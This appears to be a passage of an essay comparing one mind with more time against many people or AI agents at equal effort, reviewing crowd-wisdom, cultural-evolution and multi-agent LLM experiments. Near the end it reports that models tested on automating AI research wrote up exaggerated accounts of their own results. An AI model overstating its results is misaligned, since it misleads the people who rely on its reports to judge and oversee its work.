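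Scientists competing to solve the problem first will spread out across the methods without anyone telling them to. If all ten use the first method, each has a 6% chance of winning, while the first to switch to the second has a 30% chance. They keep switching until seven use the first method and three use the second, when nobody can gain by moving. Grim and colleagues mention the philosopher Philip Kitcher's classic argument of this kind, that scientists who selfishly promote their own careers may improve the community's chances of finding the truth. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Michael Strevens similarly argues that giving all the credit to whoever is first encourages a useful variety of methods.

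One mind can divide its work between methods without rivalry. It can assign nine parts to the first method and one to the second, because its parts do not compete for credit. It can also have some parts look for mistakes in the others' work and reward them for each one they find.

When one decision-maker wrongly rejects a project, a rival can still fund it, and this benefit is harder to reproduce within a single mind. Suppose an unusual project has a 10% chance of appealing to any given funder. A single funder will probably reject it, but if twenty funders judge it independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one supports it. A designer could get the same result by giving twenty different judges their own budgets, provided that nobody overrules them. But the designer can always take the budgets back, and will be most tempted to do so when a project looks foolish, whereas funders with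 separate owners can't cancel one another's projects.

A bad project with the same 10% chance of appealing to each of twenty independent funders is also 88% likely to find support. Having twenty funders is therefore worthwhile only if the good projects that a single funder would have missed are worth more than the money wasted on the bad ones.

### Errors that everybody shares

Many attempts protect against bad luck only if they don't all fail for the same reason. In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) models this as a vote on which of several options is correct. Some voters follow an opinion leader, while the rest use their own judgement.

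Suppose the independent voters are, on average, 40 percentage points more likely to vote for the correct option than for any wrong one. If 10% of people follow a leader who backs a wrong option, the other 90% give the correct option a 36-point lead, which outweighs the followers' 10 points. If 30% follow, that lead shrinks to 28 points, less than the followers' 30, and the wrong option can win. Beyond about 29%, adding voters no longer guarantees the right answer and can make the wrong one more certain.

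When the leader is wrong, making voters more independent can help as much as making them more skilled. For example, reducing the share of followers from 10% to 3.5% helps about as much as raising the independent voters' advantage from 40 points to 50.

In one mind, a false belief in the shared memory could have the same effect as the opinion leader. A designer can limit the damage by having some parts work without access to that memory and by checking important results with different methods. This should work for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong measurement or a faulty calculation.

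Dividing one system into parts does not help if the mistake is in the standard by which the system judges success, because a controller that can merge the parts at the right moment can also merge them according to its own mistaken standard. A system that tests medicines only on young adults could run a million careful trials without detecting that a drug harms old people. The drug would pass every internal check because all the checks use the same standard.

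Protecting against this kind of error requires somebody whose standard the designer did not choose and can't overrule. Two or three independent groups might be enough, so a large population isn't necessary. If each group has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in its standard, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that two groups both have one is 0.25%, and for three it is about 0.01%. Separate ownership does not guarantee that the flaws are unrelated. Three laboratories that all learned their standards from the same textbook could still have a 5% chance of failing together.

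## How does one person with more time compare with many people?

A larger group still makes the mistakes all its members share, just as one person who tries repeatedly keeps the same habits. Psychologists have measured how much such habits reduce accuracy by asking people the same question more than once. In other studies, which compared lone workers with teams at making things, extra hours helped much more.

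### Asking the same person twice

The average of many people's guesses is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, because high guesses partly cancel low ones. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether one person's guesses cancel in the same way. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

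Waiting before giving a second answer probably helps because people partly forget their first answer and think the question through afresh. Steegen (2014) repeated the experiment using a plan fixed in advance, but later papers disagree about whether the results confirmed the benefit of waiting.

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used far more data, 1.2 million guesses from three yearly competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects filled a large plastic champagne glass, and whoever came closest won or shared €100,000. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

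The analysis splits the error in each guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the error that everybody shares, u is the guesser's own lasting bias, and v is noise that changes from one guess to the next. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging different people's guesses removes their personal biases too, and nothing removes μ. If τ² is the variance of the personal biases and σ² the variance of the noise, the expected squared errors are

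- T people, one guess each: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T
- one person, t guesses: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

To find how many people an unlimited number of one person's guesses is worth, let t grow without limit and set the two errors equal. This gives

T = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data τ² was about twice σ², so the average of unlimited guesses by one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses by 1.5 people. If σ² is 1 and τ² is 2, and we ignore the shared error, one guess has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging a million guesses by the same person lowers that to about 2. Averaging one guess each from two people lowers it to 1.5, and from ten people to 0.3.

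These figures leave out learning. Players' guesses improved over the weeks, and counting that improvement, unlimited guesses from one player were worth between 1.6 and 2.1 people. Waiting also helped. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both together and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. Even so, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that, learning aside, one person who could wait as long as they liked between guesses would be worth slightly less than two people. Players chose how long to wait, so those who waited may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

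Adding people also helped only up to a point. In 2015 the competition drew more than 400,000 guesses. Their geometric mean, an average suited to guesses that are often wrong by a large factor, was 86% too high, and about half of the individual guesses were closer.

### Guessing and inventing

The casino players could not check a guess before the competition ended, so the best use of many guesses was to average them. An inventor can usually test an attempt and keep it if it works. Suppose Clara's guesses centre on 15,000 and the glass holds 22,000 objects. The average of a thousand of her guesses will still be about 15,000. But if somebody told her after each guess how far off it was, one guess of 22,000 would be enough, and she could keep each new guess close to her best so far.

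Her habits would still hold her back if she only ever guessed between 14,000 and 16,000. A personal bias harms estimation whenever it shifts the average, but it harms invention mainly when it keeps a person from ever trying the thing that works. The casino data therefore don't show that one inventor can never be worth more than two.

Inventors do have to estimate some things, though. An engineer deciding which of two half-built designs to spend another year on can't test the finished machines. Making a second estimate a week later will help her a little, but getting a colleague's estimate will probably help more.

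### Larger groups in the laboratory

Experiments on group size usually ask people to make something, score the result, and let others learn from it. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had students, 366 males according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players could make simple arrowheads or more complicated fishing nets. Larger groups were more likely to retain both skills and improve them.

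Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse than expected for their number of members. A group of sixteen has more members who might keep making nets, so it should keep the skill more often even if size makes nobody better at it.

*Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of ending up with only arrowheads. On that estimate, both members of a pair would end up without nets 64% of the time, and all sixteen members of the largest groups less than 3% of the time. The observed numbers of groups without nets did not differ significantly from predictions made this way. The reply added that theorists expect group size to matter mainly through this sampling effect.

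As in Henrich's model, those sixteen chances need not belong to sixteen people, but the experiment could not test this. Everyone in it played in a group, so Derex had to estimate the 80% figure.

Larger groups did better in two other experiments. In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains in which each newcomer learned from one person with chains in which five newcomers could learn from five people. The tasks were editing an image and tying knots, and *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the chains with five people to learn from were markedly more successful. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found an advantage for larger groups.

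Experiments with paper planes gave the opposite result. Caldwell and Millen found in 2010 that people who saw two or three earlier planes did no better than people who saw one. But everyone had the same total time to look, so people with more planes had less time for each. Fay and colleagues allowed a minute and a half for each plane and still found no benefit. Over eight rounds, flight distance rose by 1.2 metres in chains with one builder per round and by 0.2 metres in chains with two, and fell by 0.2 metres in chains with four.

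The results may conflict because learners could ignore bad work in some experiments but not in others. In the experiments of Derex and Muthukrishna, players saw the scores and could go straight to the best performer. The plane-makers had to study every plane, and Fay and colleagues suspect that this overloaded their memory. Their finding that new planes resembled the old ones less when there were more to study supports this. It also fits Vaesen's objection that a larger population helps only if learners find the best person to copy. A single mind that ranks its own attempts would not have to study the bad ones.

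### The same effort with less contact

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size fixed and varied only who could see whose work. The participants were 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* They played in groups of six, and each player made 72 attempts at mixing a remedy for a virtual virus, or 432 per group.

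Players made each remedy from three ingredients. They began with six ingredients, and certain mixtures unlocked a new one. One series of discoveries led from A1 to A2 and A3, and another from B1 to B2 and B3. To get further, players had to combine A3 with B3. A group that followed only one series would therefore do well for a while and then get stuck.

In half of the groups, everybody saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and from the 36th attempt players occasionally visited another pair. None of the fully connected groups discovered both A3 and B3, while seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on. But their players usually took up a better ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed the same series and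 made its best remedy after only 35 attempts on average.

This is good evidence against the strong claim as applied to people, because the two kinds of group had the same number of players and attempts but got very different results. Still, five of the partly connected groups failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to follow the same series. In the other two, pairs that had started on different series switched to the same one after a visit.

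The scoring also discouraged exploration, because players earned points for every remedy and anyone who left a good A remedy to try the B series lost points at first. A player rewarded only for the best final remedy would have had more reason to explore. One person with 432 attempts and a notebook might have followed the A series, then the B series, and then combined them, but the experiment did not test this.

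An earlier study by Mason and Watts found that better-connected groups did better even on a map with many separate peaks. Derex and Boyd say the results differ because Mason and Watts's players could jump from any point on the map to any other. A group stuck on a low peak could escape in one move, whereas a remedy-maker had to find B1 and B2 before B3.

### Giving one person the whole group's time

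Most experiments that include lone workers give them less total time than the groups. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could make in the same time. But six people who work for an hour put in six hours in total. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* raises a similar doubt about an experiment with a four-level puzzle box. Groups of children opened levels that no child opened alone, but the children working alone had less total time than the groups.

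In 2018, Miton and Charbonneau argued more generally that a group's results may improve because its members learn faster together, without the group achieving anything one person couldn't. The tasks are also so simple that one person could often solve them given enough time. On this view, a fair comparison gives one person as much time as the whole group or chain had in total.

A few experiments have made this comparison. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to build a basket in five minutes from string, newspaper, bubble wrap and similar materials, and to carry as much rice in it as they could. Ten people built six baskets each, while another 180 worked in chains of six and built one basket each. Depending on the chain, they could inspect earlier baskets, watch the previous builders at work, or get advice from them.

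All ten lone builders carried more rice with their last basket than with their first, as did seven or eight of the ten chains of each kind. The amounts did not differ significantly, though with ten cases of each kind the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Advice made baskets stronger. Counting only baskets after the first, one of 50 broke in the advised chains, compared with 15 of 50 among the lone builders. But the advisers spent time in addition to the builders, so these chains used more than six people's building time. Zwirner and Thornton also suggest that people with only one attempt may have been more careful.

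In the paper-plane experiment, thirty-one people built eight planes each and gained 1.4 metres, about as much as chains of eight people. Chains with four builders per round had four times as much building time but gained nothing. However, these figures are averages over all the planes. A group judged by its best plane would look better, because the best of four first attempts already flew farther than a typical single attempt.

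The most informative test is in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024). In it, 570 students played a game in which simple tools lead to better tools, which let players cut and carve logs for a totem pole. Some students played alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Others played one session each, either in chains of four or in groups of two or four who could see one another's discoveries. The rest played alone for 50 minutes without a break.

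After 100 minutes of total playing time, the students who had played alone over four days scored on average 285 points more than chains of four. Chains and groups of four scored about the same. After 50 minutes, the lone players who had come back for a second day were 124 points ahead of the pairs.

Most of the lone players' lead over the chains seems to have come from practice. Every new player in a chain inherited the recipes for earlier tools but had to make the tools again before using them. By the fourth session, this took 8.7 of the 25 minutes. Lone players, who had made their tools before, took 3.2 minutes even though they had more to remake. Players in chains also inherited no record of combinations that had failed.

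Groups lost time by duplicating each other's work. In groups of four, only 34% of a player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 39% for the fourth player in a chain. Group members also had to keep checking what the other three had found. But they finished in 25 minutes, while the lone player needed four days.

Derex and colleagues doubt that equal total time is a fair test, because the lone player gets four times as much practice as anyone in a chain. The objection makes sense if the aim is to find out whether people learn from one another. But if the question is whether hours can replace people, the practice is part of the benefit of the extra hours. A better reason for caution is that the lone players could think about the game between sessions, and nobody counted that time.

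### Pooling ideas without talking

Research on brainstorming separates the effect of having several people from the effect of their talking to one another. Taylor, Berry and Block, in *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (1958), compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked alone for the same time. They pooled each set's ideas and counted duplicates once. The sets produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups.

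Much of the loss in brainstorming groups comes from taking turns. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms but had them wait while others spoke, and these people too produced far fewer ideas. Fay and colleagues cite later work in which the number of ideas per person fell as brainstorming groups grew.

These experiments show that contact can hinder people, but they don't show that one mind does better than four, since both sides had four people. One person with four times as long might run out of ideas, or get past the obvious ones to something better. Turn-taking limits conversation, but one mind with a shared memory would not need it.

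### What the laboratory leaves out

When people could test what they made, one person working extra sessions did as well as or better than chains of four to eight people. This supports the idea that more time for one person can replace more people, but only on a small scale. To match a group of sixteen in Derex's 2013 experiment, one person would have had to play for 640 minutes, and the losses in Henrich's model concern groups of hundreds or thousands.

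The tasks also favour the lone worker, and more time would not correct this. Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, advise experimenters to choose unfamiliar tasks so that nobody can rely on earlier knowledge. This makes improvement easier to measure, but it removes most of the differences in training that could make a second person useful. If one of the basket-builders had been a sailor, the others in the chain could have learned knots that none of them would have worked out in half an hour.

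Some products, such as the signs people use to communicate, need other people to shape them. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* describes an experiment in which each participant played 42 drawing games, either all with the same partner or six with each of seven partners. Fay and colleagues report that the signs that developed in the larger communities were easier for newcomers to learn. More games with the same partner would probably not have had this effect, because two people who understand each other have no reason to make their signs clear to anyone else.

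People also differ from machines in ways that affect both sides of the comparison. The students who played for 50 minutes without a break did no better than chains or pairs. They tried 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second, while those who returned on another day kept up their pace. A machine does not get tired or bored, so the unbroken session probably understates what one machine could do with more time. The chains did badly because people can't pass on their skill along with their recipes. A program can pass on a complete copy of its memory, so a chain of four programs would be hard to distinguish from one program that ran four times as long.

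A casino player had to wait weeks for an old guess to lose its influence, but a designer can immediately restart a program without its earlier answer. Restarting doesn't remove the program's lasting tendencies, so the gain from trying again depends on how much of its error repeats from one run to the next, which only experiments on programs can measure.

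## How do one AI agent and many compare at equal compute?

Experimenters can count every step a program takes, so they can compare one AI agent with a group of agents more fairly than psychologists can compare one person with a group of people. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that works towards a goal in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. For agents built on language models, experimenters usually measure effort in tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model reads or writes. Two systems that run the same model and use the same number of tokens use roughly the same compute.

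### Copying the leader

Two older experiments used much simpler programs. *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains* (Fontanari, 2014) simulated groups of agents solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each of the ten letters stands for a different digit. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign the digits, and only one gives a correct sum (526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970). Each agent holds one complete assignment. On its turn, it either swaps the digits of two random letters or copies one letter's digit from the agent whose sum is currently closest to being right. Fontanari counted every turn by every agent, so a larger group's total included the work of its extra agents.

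Agents that never copied needed about 4.1 million turns in total, regardless of how many there were. Seven agents that copied on 60% of their turns needed about 150,000, nearly thirty times fewer. Twenty agents that copied at the same rate needed about 29 million, seven times as many as agents that never copied.

Fontanari suggests that the larger group follows bad leaders, because an assignment can come close to the right sum with most of its digits wrong. In a group of six, the best score typically changed every three to five rounds. In a group of seventeen, one score could stay on top for hundreds or thousands of rounds while all the other agents copied the leader. Less copying solves the problem. At a copying rate of 50% instead of 60%, twenty agents needed about a twentieth as many turns as independent ones, and at 30% the best group size was around 270. Letting each agent see only one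 other also helps.

The strong claim fails here, because the same number of turns achieves much more in some arrangements than in others. But the thirtyfold gain is poor evidence that separate minds are what helps. Copying was the only form of selection in the model, so agents that never copied kept swapping digits whether or not the sum improved, and did slightly worse than random guessing. A lone searcher that saved its best assignment and sometimes went back to it might also have gained a good deal, but Fontanari did not include one.

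### Generations or fresh starts?

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared successive generations of learners with one long-lived learner. The learners were programs that used trial and error to memorise a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route between cities. In one version, each generation started as an untrained neural network and practised alongside trained networks from the previous generation, which it saw less often as training went on. It received no reward for imitating them. On the digit task, the second generation outperformed a single network that had trained for as long as five generations combined.

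The total experience may not have been equal, though. Each generation had three to eight members learning in parallel, and the formula Cook and colleagues use to equalize experience includes the number and length of generations but not the number of members. If the long-lived network trained alone, the generations had several times as much experience in total.

Part of the advantage comes from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time tends to keep relying on what it learned first and to stop improving too early. Cook and colleagues therefore also tried resetting the last two layers of a network during training, so that it had to relearn them. This helped even without generations. Combining generations with resetting scored higher than either alone, so resetting does not seem to be the whole explanation.

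Each new generation adds a fresh learner that can still watch the old one. A single system could do the same by saving its old network and training a new one beside it. The generations also run one after another, so they don't require many machines. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one long, uninterrupted run uses compute badly than that separate minds are necessary.

In another version, the networks adapted to new problems without further training. They had first learned how to learn from others by watching an expert program that could see the whole problem, an advantage the single-lifetime learners lacked. Accumulation worked best when this expert made some mistakes. With a nearly perfect expert, the networks relied on imitation and explored too little, and with a very erratic one they never learned to imitate. Copying also helped Fontanari's agents only up to a point.

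### One line of thought against a team

Neither of these experiments used language models. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one language-model agent and several kinds of agent team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required linking several facts, for example to find where the director of a film's sequel went to school. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

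A single agent used the whole compute budget on one line of thought. Teams divided the budget among their members, who, depending on the team, took the steps of a plan in turn, played different roles, or criticised one another's answers. In the simplest team, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

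| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best team design | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Teams win clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. Even that win may come partly from prompts and final answers, which the budget does not count and teams produce more of. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads by three percentage points. At larger budgets it stops improving, and the teams nearly catch up. Splitting the budget hurts a team less when each member still has enough tokens for a complete attempt.

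The agents often used fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used 220 to 290 on average, and a team working in sequence used about twice as many. The single agent therefore outperformed the team with less compute, which strengthens the result.

When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in Qwen3's context with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because working in separate steps helped it filter out the random words. The single agent generally kept its lead when they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead.

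They also offer a general argument for the single agent. Anything one team member tells another comes from material that a single agent with the full context already has. The single agent could write the same message to itself and then answer as the second member would, so it never has to do worse than the team if it uses its context perfectly. This is the weak claim applied to answering questions. It has the same gap as the argument that one machine can simulate a population, because team members with different training may know things that the single agent does not. The argument also leaves out the compute needed to write the messages.

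### Dividing up practical work

Teams help more when a job has parts that different agents can do at the same time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on six kinds of practical task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded. They compared a single agent with four team designs. In one, the members worked independently and the system joined their results. The other three had a coordinator, a debate among the members, or both.

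| Task | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Research on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Choosing the best of four team designs for each task overstates how well teams perform. Averaged over all designs and tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

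Differences between the tasks explain much of the spread. When a team assesses a merger, one agent can read the company's filings while a second follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing. Messages about those two jobs took tokens that the third agent could have used for planning.

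The comparison may not have been fair. Kim and colleagues write that all systems used the same total of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. But they also report that single agents achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and teams only 13.6 to 42.4, while their overall success rates were much closer. These figures imply that the teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agents. If so, the teams' failures in Minecraft are more convincing, because they failed despite the extra compute. But the extra compute may have caused part of their success in financial analysis, which makes that result less convincing.

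Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough rule at best, though it seems plausible because a stronger agent leaves less room for improvement. A single agent scored 62.9% on office tasks, and the best team still did slightly better. No team helped much on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored only 34.4%. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

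The independent teams are the closest thing in the study to a population without selection, because they produced several attempts but nothing compared them. Their average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. In Minecraft, their rate was only 17.0%.

### Would more varied teams do better?

Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model with different instructions. Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that scientific breakthroughs will come from teams of AI agents that think differently from one another. They rely partly on the models of Hong and Page and of Zollman, which they argue don't depend on the searchers being human.

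Singer and Garzino Demo use stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of agreeing too soon. For decades most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence for it. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a researcher who stays close to the evidence will miss some discoveries, while one who makes bold guesses will usually be wrong. A community can include both kinds of researcher, but it is hard for one researcher to be both.

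This describes people well, but it less clearly describes an AI system, which can run one copy with cautious instructions and another with bold ones. Whether instructions are enough has to be tested, because two copies with the same training may have the same few ideas and differ only in how boldly they pursue them.

The equal-budget studies hardly tested mixed teams, so they do not refute Singer and Garzino Demo. Kim and colleagues tried thirteen mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Those without a coordinator scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But the mixed teams often combined strong models with weak ones, so their members differed in ability as well as in outlook. A better test would compare a team of equally capable models with different training to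 one of those models given the whole team's tokens.

Adding agents does not by itself add variety. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports simulations with 100 and 500 agents under comparable token budgets. In an existing system that repeatedly summarised what its agents knew, going from 100 to 500 agents raised a realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0% and lowered a diversity score from 43.2% to 33.3%. A new system that preserved more of each agent's own state kept diversity at 56.9% with 500 agents, and its realism rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. The simulations show how shared summaries can make a large population behave like a small one, although the agents' task did not involve inventing anything.

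### Several voices in one answer

A single model may already do some of what a team does. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before they answer. Their written reasoning often reads like a conversation, with questions and answers, objections to the model's own proposals, and changes of approach. These features were much less common in comparable models without this training, even when their reasoning was about as long.

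The number of voices is open to dispute because another language model identified them. Kim and colleagues tested that model on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, but only 69% when there were four.

To test whether the conversational style matters, they found a pattern of activity in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!" They then changed the pattern's strength while the model worked on an arithmetic game. A typical task is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

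The effect is large, but a second voice may not have caused it. With the pattern amplified, the model also checked its results against the target almost six more times per problem, which a single thinker can also do. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only a minority of the gain. That estimate depends on a language model's counts of those habits. The accuracy figures are also not adjusted for any change in the length of the reasoning.

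A training experiment points in the same direction. The experiment first trained two small models on worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then trained them on the arithmetic game with rewards for correct answers. After 40 steps of this second stage, Qwen-2.5-3B was right about 38% of the time if it had been trained on dialogues, against 28% if it had been trained on monologues. After 150 steps, the figures for Llama-3.2-3B were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model trained on neither format eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and along the way it began to produce text that questioned and contradicted what it had already written.

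All the voices share one network and one text, so by the definitions used here they belong to one mind. The work did not compare one agent with a team, but it gives the weak claim limited support, since one mind seems able to learn some of the disagreement that people usually get from colleagues. It also counts against the strong claim, because the same model solved twice as many problems when it reasoned in a different way. However, the voices all have the same training, so they can argue about what the model knows but can't add anything it never learned.

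### Deciding who learns what

Most of these experiments concern questions with known answers. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to invention. Its co-authors include Derex, whose experiment with virtual remedies found that partly connected groups did best. Ten simulated agents play a game in which they combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. There are 720 elements to discover. Each agent tries one combination per step for 150 steps, so a group always makes 1,500 attempts.

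Only the rules for sharing differ. In the standard rules, agents share nothing, exchange discoveries in fixed pairs, occasionally visit other pairs, share within a random network, or receive random discoveries from everyone. Colas and colleagues then had a language model write new rules as short programs, test them in simulations and improve the best ones. The new rules could depend on what each agent already knew. For example, a rule might send a recipe only to agents who lack one of its ingredients.

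In five separate searches, the best new rules led to 33% more discoveries on average than the best standard rule, and to 37% more in the most successful search. When Colas and colleagues kept the same senders, receivers and timing but chose the shared content at random, the advantage disappeared. Earlier work has mostly examined how many people should be in contact, but in this game it matters more that each agent receives content it can use.

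This again contradicts the strong claim, since 1,500 attempts produce very different numbers of discoveries under different rules. It is weaker evidence about separate minds, because the experiment compares different ways of connecting ten agents and doesn't compare ten agents with one. The agents also have limits that one mind would not need. They can take in at most 20 shared memories per step and can use a borrowed element for only one step unless they make it themselves.

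The best rules make the group work more like one mind. The program that carries them out can read every agent's memory and control what each agent receives, as the controller of an island program does. It can't choose what the agents try, so they keep some independence. The 1,500 attempts don't include the compute used to find the rules. Each search tested up to 200 sets of rules, with 30 simulations per set, for a total of up to nine million attempts. Searching once may be worth that compute if the rules work elsewhere, and Colas and colleagues found that they carried over to other kinds of agents and versions of the game.

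### Thousands of agents

Developers now run far larger groups, but they seldom publish the details needed for a fair comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published how results scaled with compute, but did not specify whether added compute meant more agents or longer work. Ten times the compute could mean 100,000 agents working for the same time or 10,000 agents working ten times as long. Separating the value of a larger population from the value of persistence would require runs that vary the number of agents while holding total compute fixed.

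Studies of smaller teams can also lack a comparison at equal compute. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, so the result does not show that eight agents do more than one with the same budget.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

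A system that produces many attempts also has to recognise the good ones. Tran and Kiela's results suggest how much this could help. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent was right 33.1% of the time and a team working in sequence 28.7%. They often succeeded on different questions, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have been right 39.2% of the time. Doubling the single agent's budget raised its score only to 33.4%. The larger gain requires a perfect judge, however. With the same doubled budget, a team whose judge had to choose among independent answers scored 32.0%.

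A researcher has to choose among ideas before anyone knows which will work, and recent tests of this skill in AI have given conflicting results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

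*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little. But there is no sign that the newer models were better at this task.

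The tests probably give different results because they measure different things. In *TasteVal* the model sees the results of its experiments and can change course, so a poor first choice wastes only some compute. In *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal without trying it, like the engineer choosing between two half-built designs. The labels in *TASTE* are also expert opinions, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

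If we nevertheless treat the labels as correct, a simple example shows why weak judgement limits the value of extra compute. Suppose a system writes 1,024 proposals and compares them in pairs, keeping the winners until one is left. The best proposal has to win all ten of its comparisons. If each comparison is right 77% of the time, the best proposal is chosen about 7% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it is chosen about 0.6% of the time, and with random choices about 0.1%. The system may still end up with a good proposal that is not the best. It could also judge each pair several times, but that helps only if its mistakes vary, and a casino player's repeated guesses suggest that many will not. A second system with different training might correct some of these repeated mistakes.

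Being able to run experiments does not guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Epoch did not compare one agent with a team on the same budget, so the test can't show whether a population would have done better. It is also hard to tell whether the models failed to think of good ideas or failed to recognise them.

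The models' write-ups overstated their results, which suggests that poor judgement was at least part of the problem. An exaggerated result stored in a system's memory can misdirect its later work. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores reflect recall as well as invention.

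## Does equal total compute give equal progress per year?

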